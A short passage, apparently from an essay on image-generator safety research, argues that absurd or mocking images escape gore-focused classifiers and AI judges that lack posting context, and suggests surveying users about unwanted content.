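Absurd pictures hardly appear in this research. The nearest category is "shocking" content in I2P, and a classifier that looks for gore would probably not flag a birthday cake with human teeth, Gemini's nineteenth-century senators, or the sarcastic road sign in the picture of the horse and the astronaut. Mockery can also depend on who posts a picture, as with the White House cartoon, but the judges in these studies aren't told who posted it. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu and colleagues told the AI judges what kind of harm each request was meant to serve. This made the scoring more reliable, but people who come across the picture online don't have that information.

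A company could measure some of this quite cheaply by asking a random sample of users, just after they received a picture, whether it contained anything unpleasant or insulting that they hadn't asked for. This would pick up cases like the cake and perhaps the road sign, but it would leave out people who appear in pictures someone else made.
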